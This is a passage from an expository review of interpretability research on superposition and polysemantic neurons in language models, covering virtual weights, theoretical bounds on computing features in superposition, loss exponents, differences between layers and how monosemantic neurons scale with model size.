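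The size of a weight was a poor guide to whether it was useful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights helpfully pointed to parts of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to word endings in European languages, mainly French, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script. A third feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs came from the position in the text. Position's direct contribution and its contribution through attention nearly cancelled, so either one alone was misleading.

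In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, about 48 percent were helpful on average, about 40 percent were harmful, and the rest had no effect. The helpful weights' combined effect on the loss was about 13 times that of the harmful ones. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful.

Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 from about 3.4, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. Even then, tens of millions of weights remained, so the model was still far from readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that a much sparser description would require better units, such as groups of tokens in the same language. Nobody can simply delete these connections from the original model, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that also determine millions of others.

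The connection from "IN" to "utions" passes through no neuron. A negative bias, a penalty on neuron activations or a new activation function could affect it only indirectly, by changing what else the model learns. The transcoder results suggest that cleaner units in the MLP layer would not remove interference between them, although some of the transcoder's own features were polysemantic. Turner and colleagues also think the four attention heads are probably polysemantic, but they did not test this.

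The size of the effect in larger models is uncertain. Random directions overlap by about 1/16 in 256 dimensions and 1/64 in 4,096, so each pair of units should interfere less in a wider model, though there are many more pairs. Anthropic's researchers earlier saw many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens, and suspected that these came from interference. They did not measure whether those weights raised the loss.

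### Storing features and computing with them

Researchers have tested most toy interventions on networks that only have to store and recover features. An MLP layer also computes new features from old ones. For example, if "is in French" and "mentions a dog" are already present, a layer might compute whether both are true.

With inputs of 0 or 1, a single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two features as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair becomes impractical. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a layer can compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons by sharing neurons among pairs.

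In their construction, each neuron has a bias of −1 and an input weight of 1 from each feature in a random subset, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present. A later layer detects whether a text is in French and mentions a dog by averaging the outputs of all neurons connected to both features. Suppose there are 20 of them. If both features are present, all 20 fire and the average is at least 1. If the text is in French and about law, only the neurons also connected to "law" fire. If there are two of those, the average is 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from 1.

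Every neuron in this construction is polysemantic, and the negative bias lets features share neurons, as in the compound-word neurons. Jermyn and colleagues got monosemantic neurons from a starting bias of −1, but their task mainly required detecting single features.

Hänni and colleagues' theorem assumes that each feature is either present or absent and that only a small, fixed number are present at once. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors are very large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the factor in the related result for inputs without superposition is about 25 billion. The theorem shows that sharing neurons can work in principle, but gives little indication of how many neurons a real layer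 needs.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights. Recovering an AND from a trained layer therefore does not show that the model learned to compute it, or that later layers use it.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines how far this sharing can go. Storing *N* features that are rarely active together takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *N*. Computing *N* pairwise ANDs takes at least about √(*N* log *N*) neurons, and the paper describes a network that comes close to this limit. Ignoring constant factors, a million output features would need about 20 dimensions to store and about 4,500 neurons to compute, compared with a million neurons if each feature had its own.

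Their bound applies to features that are either present or absent, with at most two active at once. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision, and a network design that can compute any chosen list of ANDs when given the right weights. A network for one particular list might need fewer neurons. Under these assumptions, features can share neurons less when the network computes with them than when it only stores them. Even so, a layer with one neuron per feature would be more than 200 times as wide as the bound requires.

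Neither theorem shows what training produces. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network had a lower loss than one that computed 50 features perfectly and dropped the others, which suggested that it used the same neurons to compute multiple features. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the setup had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target. When they removed it, the advantage disappeared.

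Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the corrected task with different losses. Under squared error, the network again computed only half of the 100 features. When they raised the error to the fourth power, the network computed all 100 and used each neuron for 10 to 12 of them.

The exponent in the loss can determine whether sharing is better than dropping features. Suppose a dropped feature has an error of 1 and sharing leaves every feature with an error of 0.8. Dropping half of the features gives an average loss of 0.5 with either exponent. Sharing gives 0.8² = 0.64 under squared error, which is worse, and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 under the fourth power, which is better. Cross-entropy is a different function, but it also penalizes a few complete failures heavily. The experiment is the most direct support for the idea that squared error can make toy neurons look cleaner than they would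 under another loss.

### Differences between layers

The early layers of a language model seem to be the most polysemantic. For the Pythia models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* estimated that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. That estimate relies on the proxy based on biases and input weights, and this proxy would misrank the toy neurons of Jermyn and colleagues. The compound-word neurons are more convincing evidence. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model fires on "prime factors" and on many unrelated phrases. But in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so the top activations alone would make it look as if the neuron responds to only one thing.

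Word combinations can easily share neurons because only one can end at any given token, so two never interfere directly. A model can therefore spread a huge number of them over a few neurons. Features such as "this text is in French" stay active for a whole passage alongside many others, so interference would affect every token. The clean neurons in the study mostly represent this second kind of feature and sit in the middle layers. One fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

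The researchers call these neurons seemingly monosemantic because they could not rule out that the neurons also respond to other, very rare features. They also found exceptions to these labels. The French neuron fires on French names in English text, and many neurons for code do not fire in comments.

Newer measurements suggest that some of the mixing in early layers comes from how researchers define features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* identified neurons in GPT-2 that respond to a particular word and tested whether they distinguish its meanings. About 67 percent clearly did not, and only 0.1 percent clearly did. Because word form matters most near the input, a test based on meanings will make early neurons look more mixed than a test based on words. The choice of test would not explain a neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and German word fragments.

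The pattern may not hold for other kinds of network. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared two stages of an image network and found that the later one was significantly more polysemantic. The units that scored highest for polysemanticity in the later stage responded to object parts and other complex patterns, while those in the earlier stage responded to textures and simple shapes. This does not contradict the Pythia result, because an image network has no early stage that joins word fragments, but it is a reason not to assume that early layers are more polysemantic in every network.

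Because of these differences, the same intervention setting may not suit every layer. For example, a bias shift might add little in middle layers, where common contexts already have their own neurons.

### Clean neurons without intervention

Ordinary training produces some neurons that look clean, and larger models appear to have more of them. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared language models from four families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of models on the same text of about 10 million tokens and matched a neuron in one model to a neuron in the other if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation.

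The number of matched neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, so a 50-fold increase in total neurons meant a 7- to 15-fold increase in matched neurons. The matched share therefore fell to between a third and a seventh of its value in the smallest model. Networks with random weights had very few matches and no trend with size.

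The matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the remaining neurons, which grew in number, stayed less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which neurons are scarce, so the most important features get their own neurons and the others share. In this model, as a network grows, more features become important enough to get their own neurons, but the number of features that share grows faster. Scherlis and colleagues derived a similar allocation for a toy network.

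A match alone is not evidence that a neuron has a single meaning, because two models could mix the same features in the same way. The method also keeps mutual best matches even if their correlation is modest. Dravid and colleagues provide more practical evidence by using matched neurons to select text from one area of programming. The selection was almost perfect, and further training on the selected text worked as well as training on text known to come from that area.

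Individual neurons can also clearly affect a model's behavior. In the Llama model, Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 23 whose description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They scaled its activation up or down on 50 questions like the one about Dallas, and for most questions this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

The rest of that circuit was harder to interpret. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large influence on the answer, and the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. One neuron in the group for Dallas responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that produces "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". Changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the top answer. Neurons like these help trace an answer, but many do not stand for one simple concept.

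Evidence from word meanings is weaker. In GPT-2, disabling neurons tuned to one sense of a word raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 2.62 for that sense and by 0.10 for the other. For neurons tuned to the other sense, the corresponding changes were 0.55 and −0.10. Disabling random neurons changed perplexity by −0.64 and −0.32, so only the 2.62 increase is clearly larger than a random effect.

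If ordinary training already gives the most important features their own neurons, an intervention is worthwhile only if it makes the remaining neurons less polysemantic. The shortage of neurons, next-token loss and shared computation favor mixing features most strongly in those remaining neurons.
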